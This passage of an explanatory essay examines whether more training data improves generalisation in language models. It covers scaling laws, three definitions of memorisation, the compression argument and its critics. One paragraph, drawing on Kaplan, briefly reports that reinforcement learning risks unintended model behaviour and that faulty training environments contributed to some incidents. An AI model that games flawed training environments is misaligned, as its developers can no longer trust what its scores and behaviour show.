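# Whether more training data keeps improving generalisation in large language models, or memorisation absorbs the gains

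## What scaling, memorisation and generalisation mean

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token, usually a word or part of a word. The model's size, N, is its number of parameters. During pretraining, the first stage of training, developers pass D tokens of text through the model and repeatedly adjust the parameters to raise the probabilities of the tokens that actually came next. The result is a base model. Developers usually train it further before releasing it as a product, in part by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

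Models trained on more text have generally performed better, and researchers disagree about why. The extra text may teach them general principles, such as those of grammar, arithmetic or human behaviour, that apply to situations no one wrote about. Or the models may store more of the text and so answer more questions from what they have stored. More data should keep widening what models can do if they are learning general principles, but if they are storing text, the gains should fade on questions the text doesn't cover.

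### Prediction and loss

In the sentence "Maria was born in Lisbon, the capital of Portugal", many places could follow "Maria was born in", so a good model might give Lisbon a probability of 1 per cent. After "the capital of", it might give Portugal 98 per cent. The loss at a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, which is 4.6 for Lisbon and 0.02 for Portugal. The model's loss, also known as cross-entropy or log-perplexity, is the average of these values over a large body of text, and lower is better. A loss of 2 means that the model is, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens.

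A model that predicts text can also compress it. A code that uses fewer bits for more probable tokens needs about 6.6 bits for Lisbon and 0.03 for Portugal, so better predictions produce a smaller file. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes modern AI as mostly harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large corpus.

Any model that has learned some geography can easily predict Portugal. But general knowledge doesn't settle where Maria was born, so a model can predict Lisbon with high confidence only if it has stored this sentence or another about the same Maria.

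### The scaling law

Goldstein, in *Scaling laws*, recounts the original observation, which Jared Kaplan and colleagues made in 2020: loss falls as a power law in model size, data and computation, a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The version most in use comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted one formula to the final losses:

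L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The fit supplies the constants E, A, B, α and β. E is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect predictor would incur because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the loss added by limited model size, because even a perfectly trained network with N parameters falls short of the ideal. B/D^β is the loss added by limited data, because the model has seen only a finite sample of text and taken a finite number of training steps. With N fixed, unlimited data would remove only this last term. Beren (2026), in *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems*, likens model size to the aperture of a telescope and data to exposure time, since more of either resolves finer detail.

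Numbers make the formula less abstract. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted it to 240 of the training runs, whose losses they recovered from the colours of the dots in a published chart. Their version is:

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their law, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For a model of that size trained on that much text, the floor is 1.817, the parameter term is 0.082 and the data term is 0.075, which gives a loss of about 1.97. Doubling the data would cut the data term by 22 per cent, to 0.058, and doubling it again would bring it to 0.045. Each doubling needs twice as much new text as the last and lowers the loss by less. Small changes in loss still correspond to large changes in the probability of a passage, because loss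 is an average of logarithms per token. Lowering it by 0.075 multiplies the probability of a typical hundred-token passage by about 1,800.

With the original constants, the data term for Chinchilla is 0.142, nearly double, and the floor is 1.69. Two fits to largely the same experiments therefore disagree by about a factor of two on how much more text could help a model of this size. Besiroglu and colleagues traced most of the discrepancy to rounding in the published constants and to a fitting program that stopped too early, which the original team confirmed. The later fit also agrees better with what Hoffmann and colleagues did in practice. It implies a best ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, which they used for Chinchilla, while the original constants imply about 70. Still, the disagreement is a reason not to rely heavily on any one set of constants. In *(Mis)Fitting*, Li, Kudugunta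 and Zettlemoyer (2025) found that the problem is general, because the choice of equation, training set-up and optimisation method can each change the fitted law.

Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that the floor, E, should correspond to the entropy of natural text, its true unpredictability, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) interprets it the same way. But E needs particular caution because it is extrapolated from models whose loss is well above it, and the two estimates differ by 0.12, about four times the standard error of the later one.

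Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, so on a fixed compute budget, a larger model must train on less text. The compute-optimal split between model size and data is the one that gives the lowest loss. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion, and their model Chinchilla supported this conclusion. It used the same amount of computation as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, and outperformed it on a large range of tests.

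The models in these experiments were trained on less text than the corpus held, so each passage was new when it came up, and the training loss was a fair estimate of the loss on unseen text. Memorising a passage that never reappears does not lower this loss. The fall in loss that the formula describes is therefore a modest form of generalisation, except where the corpus holds several near-copies of one text.

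### Three ways to define memorisation

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) use the most common definition of memorisation in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. They call a string extractable if the model reproduces it exactly when given the tokens that preceded it in the training data, choosing the most probable token at every step. If the data contain "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with those digits, the number is extractable. In their experiments, the model had to reproduce 50 tokens, about 25 words.

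The test is easy to run and gives a concrete result, but it can miss much of what a model has memorised. The result can depend on the prompt. According to *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), the early model GPT-2 continued "3.14159" with the first 25 digits of pi, but produced 824 when the prompt gave the value of e and then introduced pi by name. Requiring an exact match can also exclude near-identical text. In *How much more extraction risk do we find* (2026), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues prompted Llama 1 13B with a line from *The Great Gatsby*. The most probable continuation ended in an ellipsis where the book has a full stop, so the strict test counted the passage as not extracted. The exact wording had a probability of 14 per cent, or 36 per cent when combined with two near-identical variants.

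Extraction tests can also overcount memorisation. As a control, Carlini and colleagues tested GPT-2, which had learned from a different collection of web text. It completed about 6 per cent of the test sequences, mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and stock phrases, against 40 per cent for a similarly sized model that had trained on them. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, estimated a much larger overcount. A model may complete "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" only because John Doe is a common placeholder name. So they compared the probability of each continuation after its own opening with its average probability after openings drawn at random from the training data. In the largest Llama and OPT models they examined, 55 to 90 per cent of the sequences that the older test would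 label memorised appeared to be merely common text.

Another definition turns on what would have happened without the example. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define the counterfactual memorisation of a text x as a difference:

mem(x) = performance on x of models that had x in their training data − performance on x of models that did not

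For each of three collections of text, they trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. They measured performance as the share of next tokens a model predicted correctly. A notice printed entirely in capital letters scored 0.65, meaning that models that had trained on it predicted far more of it than models that had not. Template advertisements for stock options, thousands of which differ only in names and figures, scored about 0.04. The hardest texts also scored low, because even the models that had trained on them could not learn them. The models went through their data 60 times, far more than is usual for a large language model, so the scores are a better guide to which texts are easily memorised than to how much memorisation happens in practice.

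The last definition, from *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025), measures memorisation as the number of bits a model holds about an example beyond what the general pattern would supply. A model that has memorised the sentence about Maria can save most of the 6.6 bits otherwise needed to encode "Lisbon", but almost none on "Portugal", which already needed few bits.

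Morris and colleagues illustrate the need for such care with an arithmetic example. Suppose the training data contain the question "What is 2^100?" with its answer, 1267650600228229401496703205376, and the model later gives all 31 digits correctly. The model may have stored the digits, or it may have learned to multiply and calculated them, so the correct answer proves neither memorisation nor generalisation. Asking for a product that no one is likely to have published would be more informative. However, a wrong answer there would not prove that the model had stored 2^100, because it could have learned a sound method of multiplying but sometimes make mistakes when using it.

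Even the more refined definitions do not fully separate memorisation from generalisation. The value of 2^100 appears on many web pages. A model trained without one of those pages will do just as well, so the page's counterfactual memorisation is close to zero, even if the model learned the digits by rote from the others. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues found that texts with more duplicates generally have lower scores. They intended this, because they were concerned with rare and private information, and near-duplicates are very common in standard collections of text. For studying generalisation, however, a low score is ambiguous, because it can mean either that the model has learned a rule or that it has memorised something that appears often.

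### Four kinds of generalisation

Generalisation is good performance on cases that were not in the training data. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) defines it in the standard statistical sense, as accurate prediction on new data from the same underlying distribution. Arguments about language models need to distinguish degrees of novelty, because people can disagree about whether a case is new or a minor variation on the training data.

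The mildest kind of generalisation is to new text of the same sort as the training data. For example, a newspaper article from the week after developers collected their data describes new events in familiar words, against a familiar background. Loss on unseen text measures this kind of generalisation but is weak evidence about the other kinds.

Rare cases are harder because a disease with a few dozen known patients, or a programming library with a handful of users, may appear only a few times in trillions of tokens. Each of these cases is rare, but together they form a long tail that is common enough that most people eventually need something from it. Memorising an isolated fact, such as Maria's birthplace, is not a defect, because a model cannot infer it from a general pattern. A rare skill is different because it may share most of its parts with common skills.

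Altered or recombined problems arrange familiar material in a way that the training data did not contain, such as a known puzzle with different numbers, or two ordinary programming techniques that people have had no reason to combine. A model that has learned a working procedure should solve these problems almost as well as familiar ones, while a model that relies on stored answers should do much worse.

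The far end is wholly unfamiliar tasks, such as a newly invented game whose aim the player has to discover from a few moves. These tasks require adaptability, the ability to learn an unfamiliar task from little experience, which is central to the researcher François Chollet's definition of intelligence.

The boundaries between these kinds depend on what the training data contained. A problem that looks new to its author may closely resemble one on the web. Contamination, where the training data includes test questions or near variants of them, can make stored answers look like reasoning.

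### Why good test scores did not settle the question

According to older machine learning theory, if a class of models is too simple to fit arbitrary data, a member of it that fits real data must have found a real pattern and should do about as well on new cases. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that ordinary neural networks can fit arbitrary data. They gave random labels to the training images in CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and trained networks on them with unchanged settings. A network with about 1.6 million parameters reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training images but only 9.78 per cent on test images, no better than guessing, because the random labels contained no pattern to learn. With the true labels, the same network also reached 100 per cent in training, and up to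 89 per cent on test images.

A network that recognises ships and a network that has memorised arbitrary labels can thus have the same size, training procedure and perfect training score. The usual precautions against overfitting did not explain the difference either, since the network still got nearly 86 per cent of the test images right with two of the main ones switched off. A single network could also memorise and generalise at the same time. When the researchers randomised only some of the labels, the networks fitted every false label and still learned from the true ones, though test error rose steadily as the proportion of random labels increased.

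Theorists are still working on this puzzle ten years later. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) describes it as the question of how a learning algorithm can generalise well without being restricted to a simple class of models. One hypothesis, which Lavie and colleagues review, is that the training procedure favours simple solutions among the many that fit the data, and uses the remaining flexibility only to absorb noise.

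The random-label experiment applies only partly to language models. The image network had about 33 parameters for every training image and saw each image many times. Morris and colleagues cite a language model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, nearly 1,900 tokens for every parameter. Such a model can't store a full copy of its training text. The experiment shows that networks memorise easily when they have enough capacity, but it doesn't show what they do when the text far exceeds that capacity.

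### Three questions in one

Whether more data keeps improving generalisation is a compound question, and people often answer one part of it with evidence about another.

Epoch AI's *Scaling laws literature review* describes the same curve across a wide range of model designs and tasks. As data grows, loss starts at the level of random guessing, falls along a power law, and flattens out near the irreducible floor. The dispute is over where today's models are on that curve and whether there is enough text to move them along it.

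Lower loss does not necessarily mean broader ability. Pachocki argues for base-model loss as a common measure of progress across developers, and TheZvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls it a good candidate for one such metric. But loss is an average, so it can barely change when a model improves greatly at a rare skill. If a skill matters for one token in a million, a model that raises the probability it gives the right token from 1 per cent to 90 per cent lowers its overall loss by less than 0.000005. The Epoch AI review also cites a case in which a small amount of additional pretraining, with a different objective, greatly improved performance on practical tasks. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, are more optimistic about predicting such performance from scale. The relation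 between loss and ability should be established by experiment, separately for each task if necessary.

A model might improve at thousands of tasks because its training text covers them, yet be no more adaptable when it has to learn a task that the text leaves out. Adaptability is especially hard to judge in finished products, because their developers have added reinforcement learning and the systems can use test-time compute, which is extra computation on written reasoning before they answer. When such a system solves an unfamiliar problem, its success may come from the pretraining data, the later training or the time it spent reasoning. Only a comparison that changes one of these and holds the others fixed can show which.

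## Three answers to the question

Almost everyone in this debate accepts that loss falls when developers train models on more text, and that models memorise some of that text. They disagree about what else a model learns, and therefore which new cases it can handle.

Some researchers think a good enough predictor has to learn the processes that generate text, so more data keeps improving generalisation. Others think more data mostly covers more cases, and that scores rise because fewer of the test questions are new to the model. A third group accepts that models generalise but doubts that text alone can produce a system that learns an unfamiliar task quickly. People have moved between these positions, most visibly Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. He was once among the best-known advocates of scaling and now belongs to the third group.

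### More data keeps improving generalisation

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, defended this answer in November 2026 when he described most AI methods as ways of harnessing what a compressor learns from a very large corpus. Spelled out in full, the argument has five steps:

1. Training a model to predict text is the same as training it to compress text.
2. The corpus is far too large for the model to store, so the model can compress it only by finding regularities that many passages share.
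3. Simple regularities, such as word frequencies and grammar, run out early. Further gains have to come from whatever produced the text, including the facts it describes and the reasoning of the people who wrote it.
4. Those causes also operate in situations that no one has written about, so a model that has learned them will do well there too.
5. A larger corpus makes it worthwhile to learn rarer and more elaborate regularities, so more data keeps improving generalisation.

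The equivalence in the first step is exact. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss et al., 2023) explains it through arithmetic coding, a method that turns any predictor into a compressor. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible next tokens in proportion to the model's probabilities. It keeps the actual token's part, divides that part in the same way for the following token, and continues to the end of the text. Three tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2 leave an interval 1/16 wide, which a binary number of about four digits can identify. The decoder runs the same model and makes the same divisions to recover the tokens from that number. The compressed text takes up as many bits as the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability, plus one or two. That logarithm is the model's total loss on the text, measured in bits, so lowering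 the loss shrinks the file.

*Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Pass, 2026) proves that next-token predictors are equivalent to compressors that preserve order, meaning that if one text comes before another alphabetically, so does its compressed version. Each can be built from the other with almost no loss of performance. The equivalence fails for compressors in general if there are one-way functions, which are easy to calculate but hard to reverse. Cryptographers generally assume that such functions exist, and the standard candidate is multiplying two large primes. If a file gives the product first and then the primes, a compressor that sees the whole file can store only the primes and recalculate the product later. A predictor reading from left to right can neither foresee the product nor work out the primes from it, so it needs about twice as many bits. Next-token prediction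 is therefore a restricted form of compression, and broad claims that compression is intelligence do not all apply to it.

Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model from the scaling-law experiments, illustrates the second step. A model that gave equal probability to every token in a 32,000-token vocabulary would need 15 bits to pick out each one. At a loss of 1.97, Chinchilla needs about 2.8, a saving of about 12 bits per token. Its parameters, at 16 bits each, hold 1.1 trillion bits, or 0.8 bits per token of training text. Storing a passage can't save more bits than the stored copy takes up, unless the passage comes up again. So even if Chinchilla used all its parameters to store passages that appear only once, this would explain only a small part of the saving. The rest has to come from material that recurs.

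But recurring material can be shallow. The ordinary compression program gzip, which does little more than look for repeated strings, shrinks a billion bytes of Wikipedia to 32 per cent of their original size. The argument therefore depends mostly on its third step. Its supporters observe that a model in training picks up common words first, then grammar, then the usual course of a news report or a recipe. After that, most of the remaining avoidable loss comes from text that these patterns don't help to predict. In 2023 Sutskever gave the well-known example of a detective novel in which the detective gathers the suspects near the end and names the murderer. To predict that name well, a model has to have followed the plot and weighed the clues, because grammar and style leave every suspect equally likely.

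The last step follows from a comparison of costs. Suppose that a network needs 50,000 bits to represent a working method of multiplication, and 20 bits to store any one product. If the corpus contains 1,000 different products, storing them all takes 20,000 bits, and the method isn't worth learning. With 10,000 products, storage takes 200,000 bits and the method is four times cheaper. More data thus favours rules over stored cases wherever a rule exists. Delétang and colleagues describe an ideal predictor, named after the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, that carries this logic to its limit. It combines the predictions of all possible programs, giving a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ. For any text x and any program q, the number of bits it needs satisfies:

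−log₂ S(x) ≤ −log₂ q(x) + ℓ(q)

Here S(x) and q(x) are the probabilities that the ideal predictor and the program q give to the text, and ℓ(q) is the length of the program. The last term stays the same however long the text is. If a million-bit program captures how some part of the world works, the ideal predictor's average loss over a trillion tokens will be at most a millionth of a bit per token higher than the program's. No computer can run this predictor, and nobody has shown that ordinary training comes close to it. The inequality gives a reason to expect that more data will reveal more structure, but a real network might still miss some of it.

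Delétang and colleagues also tested whether what models learn from text helps with other kinds of data. They cut photographs into small grey patches and speech recordings into short pieces, then compressed them with Chinchilla, which had been trained mainly on text. It reduced the patches to 43.4 per cent of their original size and the speech to 16.4 per cent. PNG and FLAC, formats designed for images and sound, reduced them to 58.5 and 30.3 per cent. A much smaller model, with 3.2 million parameters and trained only on Wikipedia, compressed Wikipedia to 17 per cent but made the image patches more than twice as large. The two models differ in both size and training data, so we can't tell from this comparison which mattered. Predicting the brightness of neighbouring pixels is also very different from understanding a picture. Still, Chinchilla's parameters did not change during the test, so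 it must have been picking up the patterns of an unfamiliar medium from each 2,048-byte input.

One objection is that these figures leave out the model, which is needed to decompress the file. Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes. If the model is counted in the compressed size, Llama 2 turns one gigabyte of Wikipedia into about 14. Delétang and colleagues conclude that the amount of data sets a hard limit on how large a model can usefully be as a compressor.

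That limit is far off when the data are a whole training corpus. At roughly four bytes of text per token, Chinchilla's corpus comes to 5.6 terabytes. The model takes up 0.14 terabytes and the compressed text about 0.5, so the total is 11 per cent of the original. It is also possible to avoid sending the trained model. *tufazip* (He, 2026) compressed a billion bytes of Wikipedia to 105 million with a network that keeps learning as it reads the file. The decoder repeats the same learning, so it needs only a starting network of 4.33 megabytes. The 105 million bytes include this network and the decoding program. Pretraining works the same way when the model sees each text once, because it predicts each passage before learning from it.

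A harder objection concerns the third step. Each bit a model saves lowers the loss by the same amount, whether the model saves it by recalling a fact or by reasoning. When simple patterns run out, the remaining loss includes the detective's announcement, but also millions of birthplaces, product codes and minor football results. A model could keep lowering its loss for a long time by learning these, without getting much better at anything new. Supporters of the compression argument can reply that where a rule exists, it takes less space than the facts it covers, so a model with limited storage should favour it. They can add that knowledge also helps solve new problems. Both replies are reasonable, but neither establishes how much of the latest improvement comes from rules, which depends on what the text contains and how real networks use their capacity.

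### Memorisation absorbs the gains

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests of unfamiliar puzzles, gave the coverage argument its most careful form in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). As He paraphrases it, intelligence for Chollet is the efficiency with which a system turns its prior knowledge and experience into new abilities. On this definition, a high score says little about a system's intelligence until one knows how much practice it had. The argument runs:

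1. A system can become skilled at a task by learning efficiently or by having an enormous amount of experience with it.
2. Training text and tests both draw on things that people commonly do, so a larger corpus contains more of the test questions, more close variants of them and more of the methods that solve them.
3. Scores therefore rise with more data even if the model gets no better at questions that its data do not cover.
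4. The world keeps producing situations that no corpus covers.
5. Rising scores are thus poor evidence of improving generalisation, and models will keep failing in unfamiliar situations.

A little algebra shows why scores alone cannot settle the matter. Let c be the share of test questions that the training data cover, a the model's accuracy on those questions and u its accuracy on the rest:

score = c × a + (1 − c) × u

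A model might get 95 per cent of covered questions right and 20 per cent of uncovered ones. If its training data cover half the test, it scores 57.5 per cent. If more data raise the coverage to 90 per cent, it scores 87.5 per cent, even though its accuracy on each kind of question is unchanged. Under the compression argument, accuracy on uncovered questions would rise as well, but readers can't distinguish the two cases from the overall score alone.

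Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, made a related case long before large language models existed. In experiments published in 1998, he trained small neural networks to repeat a binary number. All the training numbers were even, so they ended in 0. People who see a few such examples assume they should copy whatever number comes next. The networks copied new even numbers well, but when given an odd number, they still tended to end it with 0. Marcus concluded that the networks generalised within the range of their training examples and failed outside it, because they had not learned the abstract rule "repeat the input". His networks were tiny and, unlike modern language models, had to learn each digit separately, so the result doesn't transfer directly. But his distinction between generalising within the range of the training examples and generalising outside it remains central to the dispute.

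In interviews and essays from 2023 and 2024, Chollet described a language model as a store of small programs, or templates for reasoning, which it retrieves and blends to suit a prompt. One template for solving simultaneous equations covers thousands of textbook exercises, so a compact model can handle a great many exercises without storing their text. The objection that models are too small to hold their training text, based on the arithmetic about Chinchilla's capacity, therefore doesn't apply to this account. But the account also weakens the case for memorisation considerably, because a template that works on problems with new numbers and new wording is a general rule with a limited range. Chollet and the defenders of compression then agree that models learn rules, but disagree about how far the rules reach and whether a model can make new ones when it needs them.

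When a model solves a problem that looked new, defenders of the coverage argument can always say that some unnoticed template covered it. Critics can object that an argument that accommodates every success this way doesn't explain any of them. It becomes testable only if its defenders say in advance which problems the training data doesn't cover. Chollet did this with ARC-AGI by designing puzzles that need very little prior knowledge and keeping some of them private.

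Chollet has also changed his assessment. When OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did well on the first ARC-AGI test in December 2024, he called it a genuine breakthrough and said the system could adapt to tasks it had not met before. In a talk in June 2025, he credited the change to test-time adaptation, methods that let a system adjust or search for a solution while it works on a problem. This was a substantial concession about AI systems, because he had previously argued that large language models could not adapt in this way. But he still held that larger pretraining runs had produced little progress on the test. His position since then has been closer to the view that something must be added to pretraining than to the view that memorisation absorbs all the gains.

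Marcus has conceded less. In 2025 he argued that systems such as o3 had improved partly because their developers had combined them with symbolic tools, including programs that run code, as he had long recommended. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), he still calls language models unreliable and cites studies in which companies saw little return on their spending. He accepts that there is an argument that things are improving, but doubts that they will improve fast enough to justify the trillions of dollars invested. This claim is about speed and money, and could be true even if models generalise better every year. In making it, he neither withdraws the argument from his early experiments nor adds evidence for it.

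### Data helps, but adaptability needs something more

The argument from experience accepts much of the case for compression and denies that it goes far enough:

1. Pretraining on more text teaches a model patterns that apply beyond the text.
2. Text mostly records what people concluded. It contains much less of the trial and error by which they got there, and it cannot tell a model how the model's own actions will turn out.
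3. Some knowledge is in no text at all, because no one has discovered it yet or because it belongs to one workplace, machine or person.
4. A system that acts, observes the results and changes its behaviour can acquire this knowledge.
5. A generally adaptable system therefore needs a way to learn from experience, however much text it has read.

David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, made this case in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). The paper argued that in fields such as mathematics and programming, developers had nearly exhausted what human data could teach, and that new theorems and technologies lie outside such data by definition. In its thought experiment, a system trained to reason as people did 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem through spirits, and one trained to reason as they did 300 years ago might use Newton's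 mechanics. People moved from one framework to the next by making predictions, testing them and revising their ideas, and Silver and Sutton think AI systems must do the same. Their main example was AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that started from about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs.

Sutskever reached a similar conclusion for different reasons. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said models generalise much worse than people do. He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, learns every known technique and becomes one of the best competitors, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever thinks current models resemble the first, only with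 far more practice. He called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and said the field was returning to an age of research, now with much larger computers.

Silver and Sutton want systems to get more experience of the right kind, while Sutskever thinks that systems learn too little from the experience they get. He also doubted that reinforcement learning, as companies then used it, would fix this, because companies tend to build training tasks that resemble the tests on which they hope to do well. The coverage argument therefore applies to practice tasks as well as text, since a model can gain skill from a thousand practice tasks just as it can from a trillion tokens. So a high score after reinforcement learning is no better evidence of adaptability than a high score after pretraining, unless the test tasks differ from the practice tasks.

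More recent evidence that something besides pretraining matters comes from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a response to Pachocki's proposal that AI companies agree on common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Kaplan, who helped discover the scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 against 149.

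These pairs show that base-model loss does not determine what a finished system can do. They don't show that reinforcement learning makes a system adaptable. The o1 and o3 models also spend much more computation on reasoning before they answer, and a model's overall score can rise because it has practised the kinds of problem in the tests. Kaplan was discussing how to regulate the pace of AI development, and did not claim that data scaling has a ceiling. 凤凰网 also reports his concern that limits on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of unintended behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of environments for such training, and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

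The best objection to the argument from experience is that pretraining already teaches models to learn. Documents often establish a pattern early and continue it later, so a model that picks up the pattern from the opening will predict the rest better. Researchers call this ability in-context learning. A user can put a few examples of an invented task in the prompt, and the model will often continue correctly without any change to its parameters. Chinchilla's compression of images and speech is another example. If this ability improves with more data, text alone might eventually be enough.

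Those who favour learning from experience can answer that in-context learning is temporary. Whatever the model works out is lost when the conversation ends, unless someone saves it and supplies it again, whereas an employee keeps what they learned in their first month. This reply has some force, but it concerns memory more than adaptability. A system that learned any new task within an hour and then forgot it would still be highly adaptable in Chollet's sense. Sutskever's reply, that models need many more examples than people do, is stronger, and researchers can measure the difference.

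Another objection is that later training may add little of its own. Pachocki's word "harnessing" suggests that reinforcement learning mostly directs abilities that pretraining has already produced. Similarly, Raschka (2026) argues in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining gives a model knowledge, later training lets the model access it, and the surrounding software lets the model apply it. On this account, data and experience complement each other, because practice helps only a model that knows enough to make reasonable attempts. The history of OpenAI's models gives some support to both sides. TheZvi infers from the company's published losses that its progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and reasoning, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, and that pretraining then began to improve again.

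### Where the answers part

All three answers are compatible with falling pretraining loss. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Larger models or better training methods can also lower loss, so the trend alone is weak evidence about the effect of more data. The three answers differ in their predictions on narrower points.

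To test whether more training text raises accuracy on uncovered questions (u in the formula above), researchers would have to keep the model's size and later training fixed, vary the amount of text, and choose questions with no close match in any of it. If memorisation absorbs the gains, u should stay roughly flat while the overall score rises. If compression forces models to learn general rules, u should rise too, though perhaps more slowly than accuracy on covered questions.

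Because a model's capacity is limited, it can be expected to hold fewer details of individual passages and more rules that apply to many as the corpus grows. But memorisation can also help generalisation, so it is not simply a loss. The computer scientist Vitaly Feldman has proved that, when many kinds of case are rare, a learner may need to memorise examples to reach the best possible accuracy on new ones.

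Rare skills offer a cleaner test than isolated facts such as Maria's birthplace. If developers add a lot of text about common programming languages but no more about an obscure one, supporters of the compression argument should expect the model to improve at the obscure one too, because the languages share most of their structure. If the coverage argument is right, the model would mainly need more examples of the obscure language.

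The longer a task is, the more likely a system is to meet something new. If each step of a 100-step task has a 1 per cent chance of presenting a situation that the training data doesn't cover, the system has only a 37 per cent chance of avoiding them all. If failures on long tasks cluster at unfamiliar steps, that would support the coverage argument. If they are spread evenly over familiar and unfamiliar steps, the cause is more likely to be poor general reliability, or a failure to notice and correct mistakes, which practice might fix.

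Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much later training adds to open-weight reasoning models when the base model's loss stays the same. Among models with equal base-model loss, scores on an index combining many tests rose about half as fast as they did at the frontier of open-weight reasoning models, with a 95 per cent interval from 35 to 75 per cent. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' private models. If it does, a large share of recent progress has come from outside pretraining, as the argument from experience predicts. The result does not show whether the added ability extends to tasks that the models did not practise.

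The question closest to adaptability is whether models pretrained on more text need fewer examples to learn an unfamiliar task, with everything else held equal. Researchers could test this by giving several models the same task, with no useful precedent in their training, and counting the examples or attempts each one needs to master it. If that number falls steadily towards what people need as pretraining text increases, data can produce adaptability. If it barely changes until developers add reinforcement learning or a new learning method, Sutskever, Silver and Sutton are right that text is not enough, and the remaining question is which addition made the difference.

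## Whether prediction still improves as data grows

According to the scaling law, more new text always lowers a model's loss, but the gains shrink towards zero unless the model grows too. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published losses showing that their base models are still getting better at prediction. It is harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from more text, or how far it carries over to the tasks people care about.

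### What the scaling law predicts

Consider a model with 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good personal computer. Under the version of the law that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted, more training text would change its loss as follows:

| Training tokens | Floor | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 1.817 | 0.173 | 0.085 | 2.08 |
| 10 trillion | 1.817 | 0.173 | 0.037 | 2.03 |
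| 100 trillion | 1.817 | 0.173 | 0.016 | 2.01 |
| Unlimited | 1.817 | 0.173 | 0 | 1.99 |

The first tenfold increase in text lowers the loss by 0.048 and the second by 0.021. After that, unlimited text could lower it by only another 0.016.

Some developers already train models far along this curve. The 8-billion-parameter model that Morris and colleagues cite was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which would leave a data term of about 0.03. Developers accept such small gains because a small model costs less to run.

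The formula doesn't distinguish general rules from stored passages, so this levelling-off is not evidence that memorisation absorbs the gains from more text. A model that learned only rules would also level off if it had too few parameters to represent more of them.

A larger model can get past the plateau, and the formula gives the size it needs. On a fixed budget, a developer who makes the model 1 per cent larger has to use about 1 per cent less text. The size term then falls by about α per cent of its value, and the data term rises by about β per cent of its own. At the best split, these two changes cancel:

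α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The data term is therefore α/β times the size term, and together they come to (1 + α/β) × A/N^α. A smaller model with M parameters and unlimited text has no data term, but it still has a size term of A/M^α. The two models have the same loss when:

N/M = (1 + α/β)^(1/α)

A compute-optimal model reaches a loss that a smaller model can only approach, however much text the smaller one is trained on, once it is 6.8 times larger under the refitted constants or 10.1 times larger under the original ones. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the refitted formula puts the size needed to reach that limit at 55 billion parameters, trained on about 1 trillion tokens. Training this larger model would take about 30 per cent less computation than training the small one on 10 trillion tokens. Chinchilla is slightly larger than 55 billion parameters and is already past the small model's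 limit.

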